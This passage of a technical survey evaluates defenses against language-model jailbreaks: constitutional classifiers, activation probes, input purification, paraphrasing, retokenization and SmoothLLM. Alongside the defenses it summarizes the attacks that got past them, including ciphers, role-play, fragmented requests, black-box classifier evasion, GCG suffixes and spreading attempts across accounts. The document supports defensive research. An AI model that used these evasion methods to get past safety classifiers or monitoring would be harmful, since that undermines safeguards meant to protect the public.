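Here $y$ is the label of the whole answer, $t_{1:T'}$ are its first $T'$ tokens, and $\mathcal{L}_{\text{BCE}}$ penalizes predicted probabilities far from the label. The first term, weighted by $\lambda$, is the ordinary next-token prediction loss and keeps the model from drifting too far. During training, $p$ gradually changes from the score at the current token to the highest score so far, because in use a single high score ends the answer.

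### Human tests in 2025

Sharma and colleagues first tested a prototype that guarded Claude 3.5 Sonnet against questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single strategy that gets detailed answers to nearly all questions in a field. The 183 active participants spent an estimated 4,720 hours trying (90% confidence interval 3,242 to 7,417). They knew the system's architecture and could resubmit a failed attempt after learning which answers had counted.

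None of the 113 reports contained answers to all ten test questions with even half the detail of an unguarded model's answers. When Sharma and colleagues required detail similar to the unguarded model's, no report had more than five successful answers, and no participant had more than six across all their reports. In many of the best reports, participants exploited the grading by asking a more innocent version of the question or by drawing out very long answers that happened to contain enough of the expected terms.

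The prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, far too much for a product. A second version used a smaller model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, and a longer list of permitted content, and covered only chemical weapons. Anthropic's web page *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that this version cut the success rate of automatically generated jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%. It added 23.7% to the cost of running the model and raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points (19 conversations in a sample of 5,000), which was not statistically significant. The test included attacks designed to get past classifiers, but nobody had optimized them against this system.

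In February 2025 Anthropic let the public attack a guarded model, again with questions about chemical weapons. The 339 participants spent about 3,700 hours on more than 300,000 chats. Nobody got through all eight questions in the first five days, but four participants had by the end of the seventh, one of them with what Anthropic judged to be a universal jailbreak. Successful strategies included ciphers, role-play and harmless substitutes for telltale words. Anthropic argues that the test was easier than a real attack, because an automatic grader told participants when an answer was good enough and the company did not update the classifiers during the week.

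Simon Willison criticized the focus on universal jailbreaks on his weblog, because a jailbreak that works on only some of the questions would also reveal worrying gaps. Sharma and colleagues focus on universal jailbreaks because making a weapon takes many steps, and a non-expert needs reliable help with nearly all of them. If an attacker has a 60% chance of a detailed answer at each step, as the best participant did, the chance of getting all ten steps of a process is $0.6^{10}$, or about 0.6%. This calculation assumes that the steps are independent and that the attacker cannot find the missing ones elsewhere. The argument is reasonable for novices but weaker for experts, who may need only one missing step.

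### The 2026 system

Further testing exposed a weakness in scoring prompts and answers separately. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) describe attacks that scatter a harmful request across harmless-looking text for the model to reassemble, and attacks that have the model answer in a code that only the prompt explains. These attacks made the model less capable. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, one attack lowered Claude Opus 4's accuracy from 74.2% to 32.3%, and another lowered it to 49%. The gap between the two results suggested that attackers could find disguises that reduce the model's capability less.

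Cunningham and colleagues therefore built an exchange classifier, which scores the answer together with the prompt. It needed about 50% more computation than the older pair of classifiers. To reduce the total, they added a first stage that needs less computation, screens all traffic and passes on only suspicious exchanges. Many false alarms are acceptable at this stage because it refuses nothing itself.

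In the final version, the first stage is a linear probe, a very small classifier that takes the chat model's own activations as input. At token $t$ it computes

$$p_t = \sigma(W^\top \psi_t + b)$$

where $\psi_t$ contains the activations from all layers, $W$ and $b$ are learned, and $\sigma$ converts the result into a probability. The chat model has already computed the activations, so a probe costs almost nothing. For a model with 27 billion parameters, it takes about 377,000 operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a separate classifier with 4 billion parameters.

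Training the probe raises the same difficulty as training the output classifier, because a harmful exchange may begin with many harmless tokens. If a harmless exchange begins the same way, ordinary training pushes the score for that shared opening toward 50%. Cunningham and colleagues average the raw scores over 16 tokens, which gives $\bar z_t$, and then weight the loss at each token by

$$w_t = \frac{\exp(\bar z_t/\tau)}{\sum_{t'} \exp(\bar z_{t'}/\tau)}$$

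with $\tau$ controlling how strongly the weight concentrates on high scores. Tokens that the probe scores as harmless now count for little, so it can treat the opening as harmless without penalty. A confident alarm in a harmless exchange counts heavily. On about 7,000 recorded jailbreak exchanges, the probe did almost as well as a classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5, and averaging the two did better than either, because they tended to make different mistakes.

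The table compares the systems. A jailbreak is high-risk if it got the system to answer more than five of eight questions with at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answers.

| System | Computation, relative to the older design | High-risk jailbreaks found | Production traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100% | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
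| Exchange classifier | 150% | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two stages | 27.8% | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Two stages with probe | 3.5% | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

The final system clearly saves computation, adding only about 1% according to Anthropic. The gain in robustness is less certain because the counts are so small. At the older design's rate, 198,000 attempts would have produced three or four high-risk jailbreaks, so finding only one could be luck. The three newer systems together had eight in 993,000 attempts, compared with about 19 expected at the older rate. This is better evidence, although the questions and payment rules changed between tests.

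Anthropic also reports that the refusal rate fell by 87%, from 0.38% to 0.05%. But the older design refused only 0.073% of traffic in the later comparison, so the new architecture explains little of that drop.

Participants in the bounty program spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system without finding a universal jailbreak. Experts outside the program found universal jailbreaks against the two-stage version without the probe, using automated tools and what Cunningham and colleagues call substantial effort.

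### Probes for Gemini

Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind studied probes for a different task, recognizing requests for help with cyberattacks in prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash. Each probe takes the activations from one layer in the middle of the model, a list of numbers for each token, and combines them into a single score for the prompt. They trained most of the probes on short prompts and tested them on other kinds of input.

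Very long prompts caused the worst failures. The test prompts hid a harmful request in program code that could be almost a million tokens long. A probe that averages its scores over all tokens missed 99% of these attacks because the harmless code outweighed the request in the average, just as a long prompt hides a gibberish suffix from a perplexity filter. An attention probe, which learns how much weight to give each token, missed 88%.

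Using the highest score in the prompt instead of the average avoids this dilution, but a million tokens offer many chances for one to score high by accident. The probe that Kramár and colleagues selected lies between these extremes. It takes a weighted average over every window of ten tokens,

$$\bar v_t = \frac{\sum_{j=t-9}^{t} \alpha_j v_j}{\sum_{j=t-9}^{t} \alpha_j}$$

where $v_j$ is the score of token $j$ and $\alpha_j$ its learned weight, and uses the highest of these averages as the score of the prompt.

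| Detector | Long attacks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged | Multi-turn attacks missed | Rewritten attacks missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average | 99.1% | 0.5% | 63.3% | 47.6% |
| Attention probe | 87.9% | 0.0% | 35.9% | 43.4% |
| Linear probe, highest moving average | 1.7% | 13.6% | 5.4% | 14.2% |
| Selected probe | 3.0% | 1.2% | 26.3% | 42.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash as detector | 6.1% | 0.7% | 13.5% | 20.7% |

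The third probe in the table scored well on attacks but also flagged 75% of harmless multi-turn conversations about security. Training an attention probe directly on long prompts worked about as well as the selected design but was 22 times as expensive. Kramár and colleagues also used AlphaEvolve, a Google system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites and tests programs, to search about 2,500 probe designs, and it found one about as good as theirs.

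The new design solved the length problem but not the others. The selected probe still missed a quarter of the conversations that became malicious over several turns, even though it was trained on such conversations. It also missed 42% of the attacks that Gemini 2.5 Pro had rewritten as stories. Kramár and colleagues state that their methods do not significantly reduce the success of adaptive attacks.

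Combining a probe with a language model gave the best results. The probe classifies the clear cases and sends the uncertain ones, about 8% of the total, to Gemini 2.5 Flash. The combination had a lower error rate than Flash alone at roughly a fiftieth of the cost, although the uncertainty ranges for the error rates overlap.

### The arithmetic of false alarms

As with perplexity filters, the false-alarm rate largely determines whether a trained detector is usable. If a service receives one million harmless prompts a day, a detector with a false-alarm rate of 1% blocks 10,000 of them. At 0.38% it blocks 3,800, and at 0.05% it blocks 500. The 2025 prototype, at 44%, would have blocked 440,000.

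Suppose the service also receives 100 harmful prompts a day, and the detector catches 95. The share of blocked prompts that are actually harmful is

$$\frac{95}{95 + 1{,}000{,}000 \cdot f}$$

where $f$ is the false-alarm rate. At 1% the share is just under 1%, and at 0.05% it is 16%. For half of the blocked prompts to be harmful, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.01%. Kramár and colleagues take this imbalance into account when they set their thresholds, giving the false-alarm rate on ordinary prompts ten times the weight of the rate of missed attacks.

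An average false-positive rate also doesn't show that the people most affected are those who work in the fields the detector covers. The selected Gemini probe flagged 0.7% of ordinary prompts but 6.7% of harmless questions about cybersecurity. Sharma and colleagues likewise found that their classifiers increased refusals more noticeably on questions about chemistry.

Two-stage systems reduce false refusals. In Anthropic's final version, the probe escalated about 55,000 of every million prompts (5.5%), but the system refused only 500. Developers can also make false alarms less disruptive. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it routed flagged queries to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, instead of refusing them. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), the safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions and sometimes caught harmless requests. Constantin's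 *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that in August the company cut the model's biology blocks by about 85% to reduce false alarms.

### Attacks on the detector itself

A trained detector is a neural network, so attackers can search for inputs that it misjudges, as they did with image detectors. In their 2025 retest, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues also got past four detectors of prompt injection (instructions hidden in text that a model processes). Anthropic suggests that probes are harder to fool because a model's internal representations are harder to manipulate than its output. But the Gemini probes missed many rewritten attacks, so this advantage is limited at best.

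*Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026) provides the most direct evidence against Anthropic's classifiers. It tested an automated attack, Boundary Point Jailbreaking, with 25 harmful biology prompts on Claude Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6. The attack had only black-box access, yet 92% to 100% of its queries got past the deployed classifier, and the models lost less than 5% of their performance. This weakens the argument that disguising a request to evade a classifier makes the model's answers worse. Most of the jailbreaks in the same test did make answers worse, but a well-resourced attacker needs only one that doesn't.

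Defenders reply that a breakable detector can still be valuable if it makes attacks expensive. FAR.AI, an AI safety research organization, measured this cost for four models in July 2026. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that testers broke xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro for less than $300 each, but did not break Claude Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The comparison covers all of a model's safeguards together, so it does not isolate the detectors' contribution, but it shows that the cost of an attack varies greatly between products.

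Developers can also update a detector quickly, without retraining the chat model. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*, reports that in over 99% of cases a new classifier blocked a jailbreak technique that had prompted US export controls. That figure covers one known technique, and an attacker may switch to another.

Monitoring accounts makes it risky to search for a jailbreak. An attacker who can only send prompts learns about the classifier by triggering it, and Anthropic's 2025 page proposes investigating users who do so repeatedly. This is probably the best defense against automated attacks, which tend to need many attempts. It works less well against an attacker who spreads the attempts over many accounts, and it cannot stop someone who already has a working jailbreak from using it the first time. Monitoring therefore works much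 better against attackers with little money or skill than against well-resourced ones.

### What developers run in late 2026

Anthropic's current public model, Claude Fable 5.2, has safeguards for cybersecurity and biology. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), approved organizations can use the same underlying model, called Mythos 5.2, for work in these fields. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the preceding version, Fable 5.1, explains that the company chose a wider safety margin for the cybersecurity classifiers because the model had become more capable, and that the classifiers would continue to block some harmless uses. Anthropic had found no evidence of a jailbreak of critical severity.

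Since June 2026 Anthropic has also had Claude assess each conversation for misuse right after it responds. In *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment*, Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026) report that on Fable 5 this method flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier rated potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones, at a false-alarm rate of 1%. That rate would be too high for blocking, but the assessments include a priority score for human review, so a false alarm need not interrupt the user. In November the company began a public beta of a related service for business customers whose conversations it does not keep. Kovacs (2026) reports in *Anthropic Expands Enterprise Safeguards for Detecting AI Misuse* that the service detects misuse spread across many requests while the data stays in the customer's own cloud.

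Other developers have published less. According to Cunningham and colleagues, OpenAI's system as of 2025 used a fast classifier to recognize sensitive topics such as biology, followed by a second classifier that used more compute. By January 2026, Google was using probes to detect cyberattack requests in user-facing versions of Gemini.

Even a good detector protects only the traffic it runs on. In August, *Anthropic Risk Report* (Constantin, 2026) reported that Anthropic's bioweapon classifiers had been off for 133 million exchanges with contractors over 11 months.

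## Paraphrasing and retokenizing the prompt

A preprocessing defense alters every input before the model reads it, whereas a detector only decides whether to block the input. The defense assumes that an attack is more fragile than the content around it. For example, compressing a picture of a cat may scramble the attacker's exact pixel values but leave the cat recognizable. Rewording a prompt similarly replaces the attacker's exact tokens while keeping the question. Researchers had tried this on images for years, with increasingly powerful ways of cleaning the picture, before anyone used it against optimized jailbreaks.

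### Compressing and rebuilding images

Guo, Rana and colleagues (2017), in *Countering Adversarial Images using Input Transformations*, tested five transformations on ImageNet. Three were simple: JPEG compression, storing each color value in only 3 bits, and averaging the classifier's predictions over 30 random crops. Image quilting rebuilds the picture from patches of 5 × 5 pixels, taken from a database of a million clean patches, so that no pixel the attacker touched remains. Total variance minimization discards a random half of the pixels and looks for the smoothest image $z$ that fits the rest of the input $x$:

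$$\min_z\ \|M \odot (z - x)\|_2 + \lambda\,\mathrm{TV}(z)$$

Here $M$ is 1 for the pixels kept and 0 for the others, $\mathrm{TV}$ adds up the differences between neighboring pixels, and $\lambda$ sets the weight given to smoothness.

Without a defense, the classifier labeled 76% of clean images correctly, but nearly all the attacks succeeded. It labeled 40% to 60% of the attacked images correctly with random crops, and 30% to 40% with quilting or total variance minimization. Retraining the network on transformed images raised these figures considerably.

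The attacker in these tests had access to the network but did not know about the transformation. Guo and colleagues argued that their best transformations would be hard to attack even for an attacker who knew about them, because they were random and had no usable derivative. But both properties only obfuscated the gradient, and Athalye and colleagues' attacks defeated even the strongest transformation.

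Simple transformations have done no better since. *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026) tested JPEG compression on images of web-shop pages shown to AI agents. Accuracy was 40% against an attacker who did not know about the compression and 8.3% against one who did. The test used only 60 pages, but the difference is well outside the margin of error.

Other defenses used a generative model to re-create the image. *MagNet* (Meng and Chen, 2017) uses autoencoders, networks that compress an image and reconstruct it. Because the autoencoders learn only from normal images, their reconstructions should look normal. MagNet rejects images that the autoencoders reconstruct badly and passes reconstructions of the rest to the classifier. The defender trains several autoencoders and picks one at random. MagNet claims security only against attackers who do not have the autoencoders' parameters.

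This secrecy did not help. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *MagNet and "Efficient Defenses Against Adversarial Attacks" are Not Robust*, trained 32 autoencoders of their own and searched for images that fooled all of them. The same images fooled the defender's autoencoders in 99% of cases on MNIST and 100% on CIFAR-10. The average $\ell_2$ change to the CIFAR-10 images rose only from 0.30 to 0.45.

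Carlini and Wagner also broke APE-GAN, which cleans images with a network trained to make attacked images look normal. Their attacked images were an average distance of 4.3 from the originals before cleaning and 5.8 after, so the cleaning made the distortion worse. The cleaner, like the classifier, is a neural network, and they had found inputs that it handled badly.

Defense-GAN searches for the output of an image generator that is closest to the input, and classifies that instead. Athalye and colleagues showed that some of the generator's own outputs are adversarial examples, which a perfect search would return unchanged. The actual search was imprecise and often altered them, so their best attack succeeded on only 45% of MNIST images.

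### Diffusion purification

Diffusion models produce images by starting from random noise and removing it in many small steps. Nie, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification*, used them to clean images, in a method called DiffPure. It first adds noise to the attacked image $x_a$:

$$x(t^*) = \sqrt{\alpha}\,x_a + \sqrt{1-\alpha}\;\varepsilon$$

where $\varepsilon$ is random Gaussian noise and $\alpha$ shrinks as the chosen noise level $t^*$ rises. The diffusion model then removes the noise, and an ordinary classifier labels the result. Too little noise leaves the attack in place, and too much destroys the content of the picture.

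Nie and colleagues proved that clean and attacked images, taken as two distributions, never become easier to tell apart as the noise increases. They also bounded the distance between the purified image $\hat x$ and the clean image $x$. With high probability,

$$\|\hat{x} - x\| \le \|x_a - x\| + B(t^*)$$

The term $B(t^*)$ is zero when no noise is added and grows with the noise level. The other term on the right is the full size of the attacker's change, so the bound limits the damage from purification but does not prove that purification removes the attack.

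The evidence for that was experimental. Nie and colleagues reported accuracy under attack up to 5.44 percentage points higher than the best adversarially trained networks on CIFAR-10, and up to 7.68 points higher on ImageNet. But computing a gradient through the whole denoising process takes a lot of memory, so they used an indirect method that is exact only in theory.

Attacks with better gradients removed much of DiffPure's advantage. *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (Lee and Kim, 2023) approximated the purification process with fewer denoising steps, which fit into memory, and DiffPure's accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 74% to 47%. The older method, which computes gradients as if preprocessing left the image unchanged, worked poorly and left accuracy at 81%. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) attributes this to the diffusion model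 noticeably changing even clean images, whereas compression and blurring stay close to the input.

Kassis, Hengartner and Yu (2024), in *DiffBreak*, found further errors in the gradient computations of earlier attacks, and a problem with the scoring. Purification is random, and most earlier tests purified the final attacked image only once. An attacker who can resubmit an image needs only one lucky draw. If each purification fails independently with probability $p$, the chance of at least one failure in $n$ attempts is

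$$1 - (1-p)^n,$$

which for $p = 0.1$ and $n = 10$ is 65%. Kassis and colleagues therefore also tested a stronger defense that purifies the image many times and takes a majority vote. At $p = 0.1$, a majority of ten purifications would almost never fail.

| Test of DiffPure on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|
| Purification treated as no change (Lee and Kim) | 81% |
| Indirect gradient (Lee and Kim) | 74% |
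| Gradient through fewer steps (Lee and Kim) | 47% |
| Corrected gradient, all of ten purifications must be right (Kassis and colleagues) | 17% |
| Corrected gradient, majority vote of ten (Kassis and colleagues) | 39% |
| Low-frequency attack, majority vote of 128 (Kassis and colleagues) | 3% |

The first five rows use the usual limit of 8/255 per pixel value. With a majority vote, DiffPure still resists some of these attacks, but its 39% is below the 47% that Athalye and colleagues measured in 2018 for Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained network. The attacks and test images differed, so the comparison is rough.

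The low-frequency attack makes smooth changes across many neighboring pixels, which added noise masks less easily than an isolated change to one pixel. The attack replaces the usual limit with a learned measure of visual similarity, so its result provides little evidence about robustness at 8/255. It is still a fair test of a method whose designers recommended it for defending against unforeseen attacks.

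Kassis and colleagues also explain the failures theoretically. Purification should return a natural image because the diffusion model has learned what natural images look like. But an attacker with an accurate gradient can steer the diffusion model itself toward images that the classifier gets wrong, much as the attack on APE-GAN exploited the cleaning network.

Wesego and Rooshenas (2026), in *TARO*, purify an image by adjusting it step by step toward a target that combines denoising at several noise levels. They report higher accuracy than earlier purifiers under several adaptive attacks, including DiffBreak's, but changes bounded in the $\ell_2$ norm remain harder to remove. They also found that incorrect gradients can still severely inflate the measured robustness of such methods.

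### Paraphrasing

In the text version of these defenses, a second language model paraphrases the prompt before it reaches the chat model. A good paraphrase keeps the request but is unlikely to reproduce a gibberish suffix. The chat model then receives roughly the harmful request alone, and the defense relies on the model's ordinary refusal training to reject it.

Jain and colleagues used ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) as the paraphraser, with a limit of 100 tokens per paraphrase.

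| Attack success rate | Suffix, no defense | Suffix, paraphrased | No suffix, no defense |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 79% | 5% | 5% |
| Guanaco-7B | 96% | 33% | 31% |
| Alpaca-7B | 96% | 88% | 95% |

On Vicuna and Guanaco, paraphrasing lowered the attack success rate to about what it was without a suffix. Alpaca seldom refused anything, so removing the suffix could not help much. Its rate still fell below the rate for plain requests, because ChatGPT, which did the paraphrasing, sometimes recognized a harmful request and returned a refusal instead of a paraphrase. Judging by Alpaca, these refusals probably lowered the success rate by only a few percentage points in this test, so most of the improvement on the other two models came from removing the suffix.

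Paraphrasing also made answers to harmless prompts worse, lowering quality on AlpacaEval by about 10% for Vicuna and Alpaca and 15% for Guanaco. Occasionally ChatGPT answered an instruction instead of rewording it, and Vicuna then thanked the user for the information. Jain and colleagues suspect the loss would be greater for prompts that teach a task through examples. Paraphrasing would also harm any task that depends on exact wording, such as correcting a sentence or debugging code.

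The loss in quality is smaller if the system paraphrases only the prompts a detector has flagged. A false alarm then gives the user a somewhat worse answer instead of none. With the windowed perplexity filter from the same study, a 10% loss on the flagged prompts would average about 1% over all harmless prompts.

An attacker who knows about the paraphraser can attack it too, by first finding a suffix that breaks the chat model and then searching for an input that makes the paraphraser output that suffix. Jain and colleagues tried the second step with Llama-2-7B-Chat as the paraphraser and full access to its parameters. GCG found an input that made the model return a ten-token adversarial string exactly. They demonstrated this once and did not measure a success rate against a complete system, but the result shows that a paraphraser has the same kind of weakness as the networks that clean images.

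Jain and colleagues expect the attack to be much harder if the paraphraser and its instructions are secret. Secrecy may not be enough, since attackers defeated MagNet's secret autoencoders by training substitutes. Jain and colleagues left open whether an input optimized against one paraphraser also works on another.

### Splitting tokens

Retokenization is a milder change that keeps the prompt's text and alters only how it is split into tokens. Many language models use byte-pair encoding (BPE), which starts from single characters or bytes and repeatedly merges neighboring pieces according to a fixed list of merges. BPE-dropout skips some of these merges at random. For example, if "studying" is normally one token, skipping its final merge could give the model "study" and "ing" instead. At a dropout rate of 0 the text is tokenized normally, and at 1 it is split into single characters or bytes.

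Models usually understand retokenized text, probably because misspellings and odd line breaks in the training data produce similar fragments. A GCG suffix, in contrast, is a sequence of particular tokens, and it usually fails if the model reads even slightly different ones, as the later attack by Chen and colleagues on perplexity filters confirmed.

Jain and colleagues found that a dropout rate of 0.4 worked best on Vicuna and Guanaco. They also tried a suffix made only of single characters separated by spaces, which dropout can hardly split further.

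| Attack success rate | Dropout | No suffix | GCG suffix | Single-character suffix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 0 | 6% | 79% | 7% |
| Vicuna-7B | 0.4 | 11% | 52% | 11% |
| Guanaco-7B | 0 | 31% | 95% | 77% |
| Guanaco-7B | 0.4 | 33% | 52% | 50% |
| Falcon-7B-Instruct | 0 | 78% | 70% | 87% |
| Falcon-7B-Instruct | 0.4 | 73% | 78% | 81% |

Retokenization weakened the attack on Vicuna and Guanaco, but the attack still succeeded about half the time, far more often than it did after paraphrasing. Retokenization did not help on Falcon, for which nobody had optimized the suffix.

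Retokenization also made plain harmful requests slightly more successful on Vicuna and Guanaco, with the success rate on Vicuna rising from 6% to 11%. Jain and colleagues checked by hand that the answers were coherent. They attribute the increase to refusal training that used only normally tokenized requests, so the models still understood requests split into unusual tokens but were less likely to refuse them. They suggest applying BPE-dropout during that training too. Retokenization also reduced AlpacaEval scores, from 54.4 to 47.6 for Vicuna and from 53.2 to 48.9 for Guanaco, and it increases the number of tokens in every prompt.

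The single-character suffix did no better than the original one on Vicuna and Guanaco when dropout was on. This is weak evidence of robustness, because Jain and colleagues optimized the suffix with dropout off. An attacker could average over many random tokenizations during the search, as attackers did against randomized image defenses, though this would take correspondingly more computation.

Attackers can also resubmit a request that fails. Jain and colleagues averaged their results over four random tokenizations, so the 52% describes a typical single attempt. The share of requests that succeed at least once in several attempts could be higher. ChatGPT's paraphrases also varied at random, so repeated attempts could also raise the success rate against paraphrasing.

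### Jailbreaks that survive rewording

Paraphrasing is meant to preserve meaning, so it tends to preserve any jailbreak that works through its meaning, such as a story that presents the harmful request as fiction. Retokenization does not change the words. Low-frequency attacks on images exploit a similar weakness by making the kind of broad change that purification has to preserve to keep the image recognizable.

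In *SafeAligner*, Huang, Zhao and colleagues (2024) tested both defenses against five jailbreaks that do not depend on gibberish. GPT-4 rated the answers from 1 (highly unsafe) to 5 (completely safe). The table shows the results for two of their three models. The third, Llama-3-8B, was already fairly safe without a defense, averaging 4.37.

| Jailbreak | Qwen1.5-7B: no defense | Paraphrased | Retokenized | Phi-3-small: no defense | Paraphrased | Retokenized |
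|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nested story (DeepInception) | 1.74 | 2.22 | 2.28 | 3.48 | 3.62 | 3.06 |
| Handwritten prompts (Jailbroken) | 3.76 | 4.14 | 3.56 | 4.52 | 4.92 | 4.14 |
| Genetic algorithm (AutoDAN) | 1.20 | 3.00 | 1.15 | 4.28 | 4.84 | 3.12 |
| Other languages | 1.00 | 2.17 | 2.82 | 2.02 | 4.60 | 3.00 |
| Cipher | 1.44 | 3.70 | 3.08 | 1.44 | 3.60 | 2.68 |

As expected, paraphrasing helped least against the nested story. It helped most against jailbreaks that depend on the form of the text, such as ciphers. But it also improved safety against AutoDAN, whose prompts are readable, so it does not affect all meaning-based jailbreaks equally. A paraphrase changes style and emphasis as well as tokens, and the paraphraser, again GPT-3.5, may have refused some of the prompts itself.

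Retokenization made the models less safe in several cases. Against AutoDAN, the score fell on all three models, for example from 4.27 to 3.00 on Llama-3-8B. This fits Jain and colleagues' finding that refusal training carries over poorly to tokens that have been split up.

Huang, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Jailbreaking Large Language Models Through Alignment Vulnerabilities in Out-of-Distribution Settings*, tested paraphrasing against another jailbreak written in ordinary language. With GPT-4 as the paraphraser, the jailbreak's success rate fell from 100% to 74% on Vicuna-7B and from 86% to 66% on ChatGPT. It fell much more on Llama-3-8B, from 52% to 13%. With the weaker ChatGPT as the paraphraser, the success rate rose slightly on two of the seven models, GPT-4 and Llama-3-70B.

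After paraphrasing, GCG suffixes still succeeded 5% of the time on Vicuna, and this jailbreak 74% of the time. The two studies used different paraphrasers, but that probably doesn't explain so large a gap. Neither of the 2024 studies adapted its jailbreaks to the defense. An attacker who expected a paraphraser could run candidate prompts through any similar model and keep only those that still worked.

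## SmoothLLM: random edits and a majority vote

Paraphrasing and retokenization alter a prompt once, and a single random alteration may not break an attack. A defender can instead alter many copies of the prompt and use the majority result. Researchers had already applied this method, called randomized smoothing, to images. Unlike most image defenses, it was supported by a proof and not only by experiments.

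### Gaussian noise and the certified radius

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, make many copies of an image $x$, add random Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to every pixel value, and have an ordinary classifier $f$ label each copy. The system returns the most frequent label:

$$g(x) = \arg\max_{c}\ \mathbb{P}\left(f(x+\varepsilon) = c\right), \qquad \varepsilon \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I)$$

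Suppose there are only two classes, and $f$ assigns a noisy copy to class $A$ with probability $p_A$, which is more than one half. Then no change to the image with an $\ell_2$ norm below

$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$$

can alter the system's answer. $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution, which converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. If $\sigma = 0.5$ and $p_A = 0.99$, then $\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$ is 2.33 and the certified radius is 1.16. At $p_A = 0.9$ the radius shrinks to 0.64, and at one half it is zero.

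The proof rests on overlap. An attacker who changes the image by $\delta$ shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies by $\delta$, but the old and new clouds still overlap, so $f$ cannot answer $A$ on nearly all of one and almost none of the other. The worst possible $f$ has a flat boundary perpendicular to $\delta$, with all its wrong answers on the side toward which the attacker moves. Even this classifier still answers $A$ with probability

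$$\Phi\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \frac{\|\delta\|_2}{\sigma}\right),$$

which stays above one half as long as $\|\delta\|_2 < R$. Every other classifier does at least as well, so the theorem needs no assumption about $f$. This made the method usable with networks large enough for ImageNet, which no other certified defense could handle at the time.

Nobody can compute $p_A$ exactly for a neural network, so Cohen and colleagues estimated a lower limit from 100,000 noisy copies of each image, with at most a 0.1% chance of certifying too large a radius. This took 110 seconds per ImageNet image. With $\sigma = 0.25$, they certified a correct label for 49% of the test images against every change with a norm below 0.5. The same system labeled 67% of unaltered images correctly. For a radius of 3.0, the best certified accuracy was 12%.

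These radii are small. A change of norm 1.0 can alter 1,000 color values by 8 on the 0–255 scale, while altering every color value in a 224 × 224 image by 8 has a norm of about 12. Larger radii require more noise, which makes the images harder to classify.

### From noise to random characters

A defender can replace characters at random in text, which has no direct equivalent of Gaussian noise. Robey, Wong and colleagues (2023) tried this in *SmoothLLM* because GCG suffixes were very fragile. The suffixes succeeded on 98% of requests to Vicuna-13B and 51% of those to Llama-2-7B, but changing about 10% of a suffix's characters reduced success to around 1% or less.

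SmoothLLM turns this fragility into a defense in four steps:

1. It makes $N$ copies of the prompt, typically ten, and randomly edits $q$% of the characters in each. A "swap" replaces scattered characters with random ones, an "insert" adds random characters, and a "patch" replaces one continuous stretch. The edits can fall anywhere in the prompt, because the defender does not know whether it contains a suffix.
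2. The language model answers every copy.
3. A judge labels each answer as jailbroken or not.
4. If more than half of the answers count as jailbroken, the system returns one of those at random. Otherwise it returns one of the remaining answers.

The third step needs only a crude judge of harm. A defender with a reliable one could skip the copies and apply it to the answer to the original prompt. In the GCG tests, Robey and colleagues checked answers against a list of stock refusal phrases, so the majority vote was in effect on whether to refuse or comply. When a question is harmless, the model complies with most copies, and the user gets one of those answers.

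With swaps and more than six copies, GCG's success rate fell below 1% on both models. Two copies with 10% of characters swapped already cut it to 13.9% on Vicuna and 3.1% on Llama-2. Robey and colleagues tried many combinations of $N$ and $q$, and their headline figures come from the best ones.

The Vicuna figure does not fit well with the fragility result. With two copies, an attack succeeds only if both answers count as jailbroken, so a single copy must have counted as jailbroken at least 13.9% of the time. Robey and colleagues measured only about 1% when they edited just the suffix. The judge may explain part of the gap. When the edits were heavy, the model often replied that the question was a series of unrelated words, and judges that check for refusal phrases tend to count such a reply as a jailbreak.

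Robey and colleagues also tried an adaptive attack. GCG cannot compute gradients through random character edits, so they ran it against a substitute that randomly changes tokens instead, then used the resulting suffixes on SmoothLLM. These worked no better than ordinary GCG suffixes. This is weak evidence of robustness, since the search may have failed only because it lacked a good gradient. Other researchers have since run white-box tests.

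### The probability of a safe vote

Robey and colleagues derive a formula for the probability that SmoothLLM withstands a suffix attack. They assume that the suffix is *k-unstable*, which means that the attack fails if at least $k$ of the suffix's characters have changed and succeeds otherwise. Let $\alpha$ be the probability that one edited copy is safe. The edits to different copies are independent, so the number of safe copies, $j$, follows a binomial distribution, and the vote is safe with probability

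$$\sum_{j \,\ge\, N/2} \frac{N!}{j!\,(N-j)!}\;\alpha^{j}\,(1-\alpha)^{N-j}$$

if ties count as defended. With ten copies, this is 0.994 for $\alpha = 0.8$, 0.834 for $\alpha = 0.6$ and 0.367 for $\alpha = 0.4$. Voting thus amplifies the tendency of the single copies. If most of them are safe, the vote almost always is, but at $\alpha = 0.4$ the vote does worse than one copy alone.

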